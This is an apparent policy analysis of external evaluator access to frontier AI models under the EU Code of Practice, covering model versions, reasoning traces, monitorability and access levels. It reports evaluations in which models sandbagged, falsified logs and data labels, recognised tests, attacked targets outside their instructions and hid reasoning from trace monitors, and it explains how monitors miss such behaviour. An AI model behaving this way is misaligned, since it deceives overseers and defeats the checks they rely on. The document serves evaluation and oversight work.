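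Even if the Act covers an internal model, Measure 3.5 may not entitle evaluators to access it. The Code's rules on the Model Report refer to versions "made available on the market and/or used", and its glossary defines use to include the company's own. Measure 3.5 mentions only the market, although the drafters had a phrase that covered internal use. Recital 97 is a weak basis for reading the missing words into the measure. The wording better supports excluding a version that only the company's staff use. The rule on fewest safeguards does not change this, because it covers counterparts of versions on the market and not a stronger unreleased model, which outsiders can test only if the company invites them.

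The European Commission does, however, count an internal model as placed on the market when the company uses it for processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A hidden model that drafts part of every answer a customer receives would meet that test. A model that wrote some of the product's code is harder to classify, because almost any internal tool contributes to a product in some way.

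### A silent update to a released version

Companies can change a model without changing its name, by training it further, giving it a new tool or letting it reason for longer. A company might argue that it met its duty by giving evaluators the version it first released. Small changes can be frequent, and Measure 3.5 does not require the company to tell evaluators about them or to keep old versions running.

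The duty is written in the present tense and concerns the version that "is made available on the market". Evaluators also cannot help much with monitoring if they test a version that customers no longer use. If an update increases a model's capabilities in an area relevant to a risk, the text clearly supports giving evaluators the updated version. They have much less reason to insist on an update that only changes the model's tone.

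Companies should tell the AI Office about important model updates, but evaluators have no corresponding right to notice. Measure 7.6 lists further training, additional tools and more inference compute among the changes that can require a new Model Report. If a company deliberately makes such a change and it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, the company must complete a new full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

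The form of access affects which version evaluators test. Evaluators who use the ordinary interface may receive an update halfway through a test and unknowingly combine results from two versions. Those with a separate copy on the company's premises may keep testing an old version for months. Companies could avoid both problems by dating each version and keeping the old one available until current tests are finished. Measure 3.5 calls for neither step, although access is hardly adequate if evaluators cannot tell which version produced their results.

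### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

An evaluator's access can become outdated even when everyone knows about the new version. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, waited months for Mythos and then received a version that was no longer the latest. Kauno diena reports that the Commission had negotiated for several weeks before Anthropic made its offer. Business Standard dates the offer to late May and describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the White House restrictions complicated further. The terms were still open, including what access Anthropic would gain to the Union's systems through Mythos, so Techzine's headline about ENISA gaining access was premature.

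On 10 September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had by then had access to the model for three months. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version. The UK institute did not get it either, according to an unnamed source quoted in Business Standard, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*.

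If Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1 to customers for use in the Union, and it was better at cyber offence than Mythos 5, evaluators would have had a strong claim to access it. The claim would have held whether Mythos 5.1 was a new version or a new model, unless the exception for similarly safe models applied. It is not publicly clear whether any customer in the Union had Mythos 5.1 in September.

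Even if ENISA had received the newest version, its access alone would not have fulfilled Anthropic's duty to independent external evaluators. ENISA, a public agency, gained access through political negotiation, whereas Measure 3.5 requires companies to publish criteria and assess applications. The glossary's definition of "independent external" does not rule out public bodies, so ENISA might count as one evaluator. But the Code calls for an adequate number of evaluators for each risk, and a cybersecurity agency has little to contribute on biological weapons or manipulation. Neither the Commission's statement nor the press reports indicate that ENISA received the model's reasoning traces or a version with fewer safeguards. Its access is separate from the Commission's own power to demand a model for evaluation.

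By early December, there seems to have been no public report that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5.1 or any later version. Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discussed its system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) in November. ENISA's 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity kept the threat level at "substantial" for the two years to July. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026), that rating does not yet account for AI because the agency is still evaluating AI's impact.

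## What reasoning traces show evaluators, and where they mislead

Evaluators who see only a model's final answers can misread its results, even if they have the right version. Measure 3.5 therefore also gives them that version's reasoning traces, "if available". Outside testers have used traces to find out why a model failed a task and whether it had recognised the test. But a trace can omit what led the model to its answer, and at least one of the newest models is much better than its predecessors at keeping incriminating reasoning out of its traces.

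### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, running the text so far through its network once for each token. This run is called a forward pass, and it limits how much computation can go into that token. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model use more computation before it answers, because later passes can build on those steps. For example, a model that must give the total of a long invoice immediately has to do all the arithmetic in one pass, but if it writes down subtotals first, each pass has only a small sum to do.

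Chat models used to write reasoning steps when users asked them to think step by step. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write these steps before answering. The model tries many solutions, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that this process selects for reasoning that helps the model reach good answers, and that the trace can be candid because training does not punish its content. If developers score the trace as well as the answer, the model can earn reward by writing a trace that merely looks good.

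The raw trace is the text as the model wrote it, and it can be hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with some phrases whose meaning is unclear. Users of closed models usually see a summary instead, which is easier to read but leaves out detail. A fair summary of two pages of reasoning might omit a single remark that the task looks like a test, though an evaluator would care about that remark more than the rest. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were when the institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks through the API for users.

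### Why companies hide raw traces

The main commercial reason for withholding raw traces is to prevent imitation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that other developers could train their own models on them. A trace is a worked solution, so a rival can learn more from it than from the answer alone. It might also reveal trade secrets, such as confidential instructions or problem-solving methods that the developer taught the model.

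Traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A model might write out the steps for making a toxin in its trace before refusing, and a filter that checks only the answer would not catch them.

Hiding traces from customers may help evaluators. A company that published every trace would have a reason to train its models to write inoffensive traces, which could make the traces less candid. The reasons for hiding traces from customers all apply less strongly to a few vetted evaluators who have agreed to keep the traces confidential.

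Access to raw reasoning traces varies by model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces. When OpenAI compared its own models with others in December 2025, it used three that gave full access to their reasoning: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Google seems to have become more restrictive. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on its developer forum, users complained that Gemini's detailed reasoning had vanished from AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

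Outside testers often get more access than customers do. Davies and Bearman report that developers in a pilot risk assessment in early 2026 shared internal models and raw traces with METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Google DeepMind has stated that it may grant access to raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific aim. OpenAI has shown traces to several testers, though not for every model. Each of these arrangements depends on the company's consent, whereas a signatory has already promised in Measure 3.5 to provide the traces.

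### Whether a summary satisfies the Code

"If available" is better read as meaning that the company can retrieve the trace, whether or not users can see it. Under the clause on helpful-only versions, evaluators should receive those versions' traces "as available". Ordinary customers never get a helpful-only version, so "available" can hardly mean available to customers. Appendix 3.4 also lists chains-of-thought alongside activations and gradients, which are internal data that users of a closed model don't see.

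This reading also fits the measure's purpose, because evaluators who can read only what customers read would have difficulty discovering that a model was holding back.

The Code already accounts for the sensitivity of raw traces by letting a company choose fewer evaluators and stricter security for them. A company worried about leaks could, for example, let three evaluators read raw traces in a supervised room. It should not use sensitivity as a reason to give evaluators only summaries and present those as the chain-of-thought.

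The glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code also suggests that a summary is not enough. The ways it lists to show that an evaluation is accurate include reasoning traces that are "representative" of the model's inner workings and legible to evaluators. The entry concerns the full risk assessment, but it shows why the drafters valued traces. A summary may be more legible than Astra's compressed prose, but evaluators can't judge whether it is representative without the original. Companies would do better to supply both, as OpenAI did in a report on misaligned agents that printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from the raw traces.

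If a model reasons without writing anything down, evaluators have no trace to examine. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in internal numerical states limit what outsiders can see, even if nobody trained them to hide anything. Davies and Bearman know of no frontier model confirmed to reason this way. They mention press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets it do more reasoning without text, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. They recommend giving qualified outsiders details of a model's architecture along with its traces. Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, the AI Office can request a detailed description of the architecture, but evaluators have no such right under Measure 3.5.

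### How a trace separates a refusal from an inability

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that traces can help evaluators to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the true limits of a model. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test server, and the model answers that it found no exploitable flaw. The trace could reveal any of the following:

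- A refusal: the model finds a faulty length check, recalls that it should not help with attacks and reports nothing. The evaluator should repeat the task with a helpful-only version.
- Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging: the model finds the flaw, notes that this looks like a test of dangerous abilities and holds back to get a lower score. The evaluator should treat the ability as possibly present and report the behaviour as evidence about loss of control.
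- A broken test: the model has the right idea, but the scanning tool crashes. The evaluator should repair the tool and run the task again.
- A real inability: the model searches the wrong part of the program until its time runs out. The evaluator can count this as a failure, though a model with better tools might still succeed.

Sorting failures in this way can change a result considerably. Say a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the traces of the other 60 show 25 refusals, 5 cases of sandbagging, 10 broken tests and 20 real inabilities. The 40% score is a lower bound on what the model can do. It might solve as many as 80 tasks, and the evaluator would have to rerun the 40 that involved refusals, sandbagging or broken tests to find out.

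### What traces added to the tests of GPT-5

METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI gave it access to reasoning traces in some of the assessments, according to the model's system card. METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, mislead them about its abilities, sabotage their work, or copy itself and survive outside human control.

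That judgement was based partly on GPT-5's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR put it at 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had reached 1 hour 30 minutes. The result is reassuring only if GPT-5 was trying to succeed, so METR used a monitor built on another model, o4-mini, to search the traces of 789 runs for sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence of any. METR was also confident that GPT-5's failures on at least seven tasks it never solved reflected real limits.

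METR's staff then read some traces themselves. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR's task, but in others it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation. The automated review was useful for investigating sandbagging, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it also detected many cases of cheating.

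Besides the traces, METR relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about how it had built the model. OpenAI stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, and that there was no particular reason to expect its traces to be less monitorable than METR assumed. This information made METR much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR still warned that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results, because the tests lacked rigorous countermeasures. Readers can check only part of the evidence because METR removed some longer trace extracts and checklist details from the published report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts did not affect the conclusions.

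Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for covert and deceptive actions in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments and 4,600 samples. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. The helpful-only version of GPT-5 did so in 28%, which supports the Code's requirement that evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards. Apollo had rate-limited access to the raw reasoning and found that GPT-5 had reasoned deceptively before taking covert action. This made the behaviour much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

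In one of Apollo's scenarios, the model was under pressure to falsify a log. It did so in 3.4% of runs when its instructions gave it a goal such as keeping an aircraft in service. The rate rose to 20.7% when the instructions stated that the goal was its only measure of success, and the model often cited that wording in its traces as the justification. Evaluators who saw only the outputs would have seen the increase but not the justification.

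Apollo also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a grader wanted or what a test was for. This reasoning was less common in runs where it acted covertly. The correlation suggests that the model sometimes behaved better because it suspected a test. GPT-5 still acted covertly in some runs after considering that it might be in a test.

### How traces changed the results of newer tests

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and could see the model's reasoning traces on two of them. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

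From the outputs alone, Astra's low rate of misbehaviour would look like a great improvement, but in its traces the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Apollo had so little time. Apollo also had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise in test awareness came with Astra itself.

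The UK institute had a similar problem with tests in which Astra attacked targets outside its instructions. If the model did this only when it correctly reasoned that the targets were simulated, the tests would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. OpenAI cautioned that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking such actions.

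### When a trace leaves out the reason for an answer

A readable trace can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured one form of unfaithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the trace would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had decided it.

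Traces are more useful to evaluators than this result suggests, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing any reasoning about it. When METR tested clues that models could use only with the help of a written chain-of-thought, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clue. A multi-stage attack on a network is more like METR's clues, since a model usually has to work through the steps, while bias in favour of a user's opinion is more like Anthropic's hints.

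Evaluators therefore need a separate concept, monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace can detect the behaviour they are looking for. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness. A trace may misrepresent why a model chose one target over another but still clearly show that the model is planning an attack.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability in December 2025. Some introduce a change, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect its influence. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took, or predict a property of its output, such as cheating on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a new metric for the results, g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches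 by the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI found that most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable overall, though results were poor in one environment, which tested whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user. Monitors that could read the trace did far better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and longer traces were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did no clear harm to monitorability in two large training runs.

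### Models that can control what they write

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. Most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol came from Astra's shorter traces, which left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed at longer trace lengths, but not in every environment.

Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning, so it can do more that does not appear in its trace. The UK institute measured the difficulty of the maths problems that models could solve in a single forward pass, again by how long people need to solve them. The figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

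In another set of tests, OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about the trace itself, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra gave the right answer, but it filled its trace with a calm scene of sunlight on a wooden desk, which would have told an evaluator nothing about how it reached that answer.

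OpenAI then tested whether this control could hide sandbagging. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the traces caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging on a set of programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

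These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, not what it tends to do. Telling Astra about the monitor was not enough to make it hide its sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. In a different test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and the same kind of notice made it write much shorter traces. Some successful attacks had no trace at all. A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its traces caught every attack.

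There is also good evidence that Astra cannot hide everything. OpenAI asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly while it worked on software. Each problem normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see both its trace and its actions always noticed. A plan that needs long reasoning therefore still seems likely to show up, at least for now.

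Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its traces were still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its traces than Mythos Preview. These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three companies.

### How training can teach a model to hide its reasoning

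In experiments described in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025, OpenAI penalised models during training for planning to cheat in their reasoning traces. A moderate amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved models. With too much of it, the models learned to leave their intentions out of the trace and still cheated at a significant rate. An evaluator who only counted open mentions of cheating in such a model's traces would overestimate how much it had improved.

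Developers have also exposed traces to graders by accident. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some of its automated graders had been able to read the traces of models in training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and added that Anthropic had exposed traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

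OpenAI's two results may differ because the training rewarded different things. In the experiments, OpenAI made a monitor of the trace part of the reward, whereas a grader that can see a trace doesn't necessarily base its score on it. An evaluator would therefore want to know what the graders were scoring as well as how often they saw the traces.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that a misleading trace might lead people to take deliberate misbehaviour for a mistake. If a developer uses traces from a model trained against its chain of thought to start training the next model, the new model could inherit some of the obfuscation. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on traces in its risk report, so the training error did less damage to the company's own safety case than to outsiders' ability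 to interpret the traces.

### What evaluators need to know about training

An incriminating trace is strong evidence. If a model writes that it will falsify data and then does so, the evaluator has good reason to rule out an honest mistake. A clean trace is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it catches. Suppose a model sandbags in 5% of runs, independently, and an evaluator checks 789 runs, as METR did. About 39 would contain sandbagging, and a monitor with 95% recall would almost certainly flag at least one. But one of OpenAI's monitors had a recall of only 2.1% when Astra had instructions to evade detection on programming tasks. With that recall, the chance of catching no sandbagging would be (1 − 0.05 × 0.021)^789, or about 44%.

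METR's clean result for GPT-5 is more trustworthy because OpenAI later found that GPT-5 had little control over its reasoning traces, about as little as o3. The same result for Astra would be much weaker evidence, even with the same number of runs and the same monitor.

To judge how far they can rely on a clean trace, evaluators need to know whether any reward or penalty depended on the trace, in what share of training and for which behaviour. They also need to know whether the developer trained the model on traces from an earlier model with the same problem, and how much the model can do without writing any reasoning. Measure 3.5 does not require companies to tell them this. For the full risk assessment, Appendix 3.4 calls for information such as relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate. Evaluators who get access only after release have to ask companies for the information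 or rely on what they publish. Davies and Bearman propose that companies publish five indicators of monitorability, including third-party access to traces. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, although at least one of them has reported each indicator.

A company can also be wrong when it says in good faith that training put no pressure on the reasoning traces. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces during training only after it built a system to look for such cases. Evaluators should therefore ask how the company checked.

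Evaluators can run some of these tests themselves if they have raw traces and an ordinary supply of prompts. For example, they can add hints to questions or tell the model to keep certain words out of its reasoning. Other tests need more help from the company. Measuring what a model can do without a trace requires switching its reasoning off, and OpenAI does not plan to offer that setting for Astra. To check for hidden codes, evaluators reword the trace while keeping its meaning and see whether performance drops. They can only do this if they can edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited text.

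## How access is given, from an ordinary interface to work inside the company

Evaluators can't run many tests through an ordinary account. Some tests require editing the model's reasoning, and others need a version that doesn't refuse, the probabilities behind each token, or the model's parameters. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, which sometimes include reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view of them. Deeper access lets evaluators measure more, but it also makes a leak more damaging.

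### What evaluators can measure at each depth

An evaluator who can only send queries gets roughly the same access as a paying customer, apart from any higher usage limits. That is enough to attack the safeguards with clever prompts and to find frequent faults, but rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed ten times on average.

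Reasoning traces help to explain why an attempt failed, though rivals could train their own models on leaked traces.

Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Evaluators can measure the effect of each safeguard if they can turn the classifiers off and use a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse. Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 dangerous biology tasks as sold, 10 with the classifiers off and 60 in its helpful-only version. The evaluator then knows that the model can do many of the tasks and that its low score as sold depends on the safeguards.

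A malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole the evaluator's login, could use the helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack. Carelessness is also a risk. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations in which a third party's badly configured test environment let models reach real systems.

Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model gives to each token can measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Suppose a dangerous answer is three tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%. It will write the full answer about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001. An evaluator can calculate this rate by feeding in the answer once, whereas estimating it by counting outputs takes about 100,000 attempts for a standard error of 10% of the rate. This method works well for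 a fixed answer, such as the name of a chemical, but poorly for a long task with many possible solutions.

Evaluators who can see a model's activations may find something that the model never writes down. They can use a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the activations, such as one associated with lying. A probe can pick up the wrong pattern, so evaluators need to check it on cases where they know the answer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe several related methods, including steering, in which evaluators add a pattern to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Methods that use activations matter more now that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without showing it in its reasoning trace.

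The main risk of grey-box access is that it reveals how the company built the model. A model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list, which is the width of the network.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on the evaluator's own data. It can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a better estimate of the most an attacker could get the model to do. It is especially relevant if customers can also fine-tune the model. With white-box access, evaluators can also use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input or the parameters changed slightly. Tlaie and Farrell suggest using gradients to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make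 a model misbehave.

An evaluator who has the model's parameters, also called weights, can do all of this without the company's help. Anyone who steals the parameters can do the same, and the company can't get a stolen copy back. Tlaie and Farrell describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters.

### Why the Code asks for the version with the fewest safeguards

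Safeguards can fail after a model is released. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around them, and anyone who steals the parameters can train the model to stop refusing requests. Measure 4.1 of the Code therefore requires companies to include a safety margin for circumvented or disabled safeguards when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. To set that margin sensibly, a company needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. External evaluators need access to a version without safeguards to check the company's answer.

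Measure 3.5 requires a company to give evaluators the version of its model with the fewest safeguards, and lists the helpful-only version, "if it exists", as an example. A company without a helpful-only version doesn't have to build one, but must still provide the version with the fewest safeguards it has, perhaps the one on sale with its classifiers off. If all its versions have had refusal training, evaluators may get one that still refuses many of their requests.

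A company would find it hard to complete its own full risk assessment without a helpful-only version of the model. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning among the methods. Testers who can't get past the model's refusals will struggle to show that they have measured its abilities. If they train a helpful-only version for this purpose, external evaluators can ask for it after the model's release.

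The helpful-only version must also correspond to the most capable version on the market. One built from an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, might be much weaker than the finished model. A base model has had no refusal training, so on a literal reading it might have the fewest safeguards, but it follows instructions poorly and could get a low score for that reason alone.

Evaluators can check for this problem by giving both versions harmless tasks. If the version on sale solves 70% of ordinary programming tasks and the helpful-only version solves 50%, the helpful-only version's hacking score is probably too low.

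### Three access levels and the Code's standards

Evaluators also need information and time. A model may fail a test because its developer has given it standing instructions, called a system prompt, to avoid the subject. An evaluator who hasn't seen the prompt may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

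They match these levels to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate". According to the glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code, best practice is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art.

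| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, traces, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, sampling settings, probabilities and classifier responses | AL1 plus tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
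| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to classifiers | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. They suggest AL3 might suit a step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results. They think companies could already provide AL2 without serious security risks.

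The levels are a convenient shorthand. An evaluator could report having had "AL1 access for five days, without the helpful-only version", and readers would know roughly what was missing. The levels are less reliable as a guide to compliance.

AL1 doesn't describe what companies normally do. It includes at least 20 business days of access, a figure taken from the Code, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often got much less. If best practice means what providers accept as best, their behaviour is weak evidence that they accept 20 days. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving minimal information, but it includes details of how safeguards work and perform, which they class elsewhere in the paper as "substantial" information.

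AL1 is also probably too low for most evaluations in a full risk assessment. The Code requires these evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art, with state-of-the-art elicitation. At that stage, the same appendix applies to external evaluators and the company's own testers. It lists fine-tuning as an elicitation method, which only becomes available at AL2. The glossary also requires any method to be suitable and necessary for its purpose, so a company can't simply choose the lowest of the three standards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

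White-box access arguably falls within the state of the art, because the glossary's definition of that term includes the forefront of research, and researchers had already used white-box methods on open models by January 2026. The argument against including it was that no external evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. That argument became weaker in November 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire agreed with OpenAI to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

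The match is looser still for the access duty, because Measure 3.5 requires "adequate" rather than "appropriate" access. All the versions and traces it lists fall within AL1, but it doesn't mention checkpoints from training or information about internal tests. Charnock and colleagues use Measure 3.5 to argue that evaluators should get checkpoints before release, which goes beyond what the measure says. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current practice, that the Code is open to interpretation and that the levels will need updating.

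### Routes to a model and how to protect them

Measure 3.5 lists four routes to access: an API, the company's premises, its hardware, and published parameters. The company chooses how deep the access is for every route except published parameters, where the route itself determines it. For example, a company can return probabilities through an API, let evaluators run approved analyses on its servers without the parameters leaving them, or invite evaluators to its office and give them only a chat window.

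An API is the easiest route for long automated tests, but evaluators need access keys that work over the internet. Leaked keys can remain valid for months, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation GovAI. On its own premises, a company can use locked rooms, escorts and its own computers, which makes it safer to show evaluators sensitive material, but evaluators have to travel and work under supervision. A company-owned device in the evaluator's office saves the travel but could be lost or tampered with.

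Publishing a model's parameters gives every evaluator the deepest access to the model, with no application and no fixed end date. It also lets anyone remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the company can't take the parameters back. Publishing them just to satisfy Measure 3.5 would make little sense for a company that would otherwise keep them secret.

Deeper access can endanger a model's security, so Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires companies to take that danger into account and protect the evaluations accordingly. Appendix 4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased parameters. The duty to give external evaluators adequate access before release does not override these checks. Appendix 4 also calls for limits on how fast a model's interface returns data, to make stealing the parameters harder. These limits can also slow down legitimate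 tests, so evaluators may need an exemption or more time.

Some technical protections could let companies give deeper access without trusting evaluators completely. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. A company could load its model into an enclave, the evaluator could add secret test questions, and neither would see the other's material. For now, this requires all parties to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model, but they are still too inefficient for large computations. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can recover individual records, but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

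Until these tools improve, companies will mostly rely on simpler ones. They can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, restrict each account to what the test requires, and have evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. They can also log who connects and what they do, which makes misuse easier to detect and trace but doesn't prevent it.

Detailed logs can also let the company see the evaluators' secret questions. The Code has a stricter rule on test data before release, so logs at that stage should record connections but not prompts, unless the evaluators agree otherwise.

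### The access evaluators have received

Most of the access on public record came before a model's release, and evaluators usually had little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had three weeks, or about 15 business days, with GPT-5. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. All three periods are shorter than the 20 business days the Code suggests for the full risk assessment.

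The Code gives 20 days as an example, which includes designing, debugging and analysing the tests as well as running them. A team that brings finished tests may need less time, but a week is at most a quarter of that period. Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Companies have reason to keep testing before release short, because a longer test could delay the launch and the model may change so much during it that the results no longer apply to the released version. Neither problem arises after release, so a company that offered only a week of access under Measure 3.5 would need a different justification.

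Evaluators have had more success getting the model versions they need than getting time to test them. METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, have worked with helpful-only versions or versions without safety filters. Companies also give versions with weaker safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026) reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings.

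The amount of information companies give evaluators varies more. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as the classifiers' design and known vulnerabilities. When METR checked with OpenAI whether its findings contradicted the company's internal results, OpenAI only assured it that they didn't. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, which is a broad description of topics and sources.

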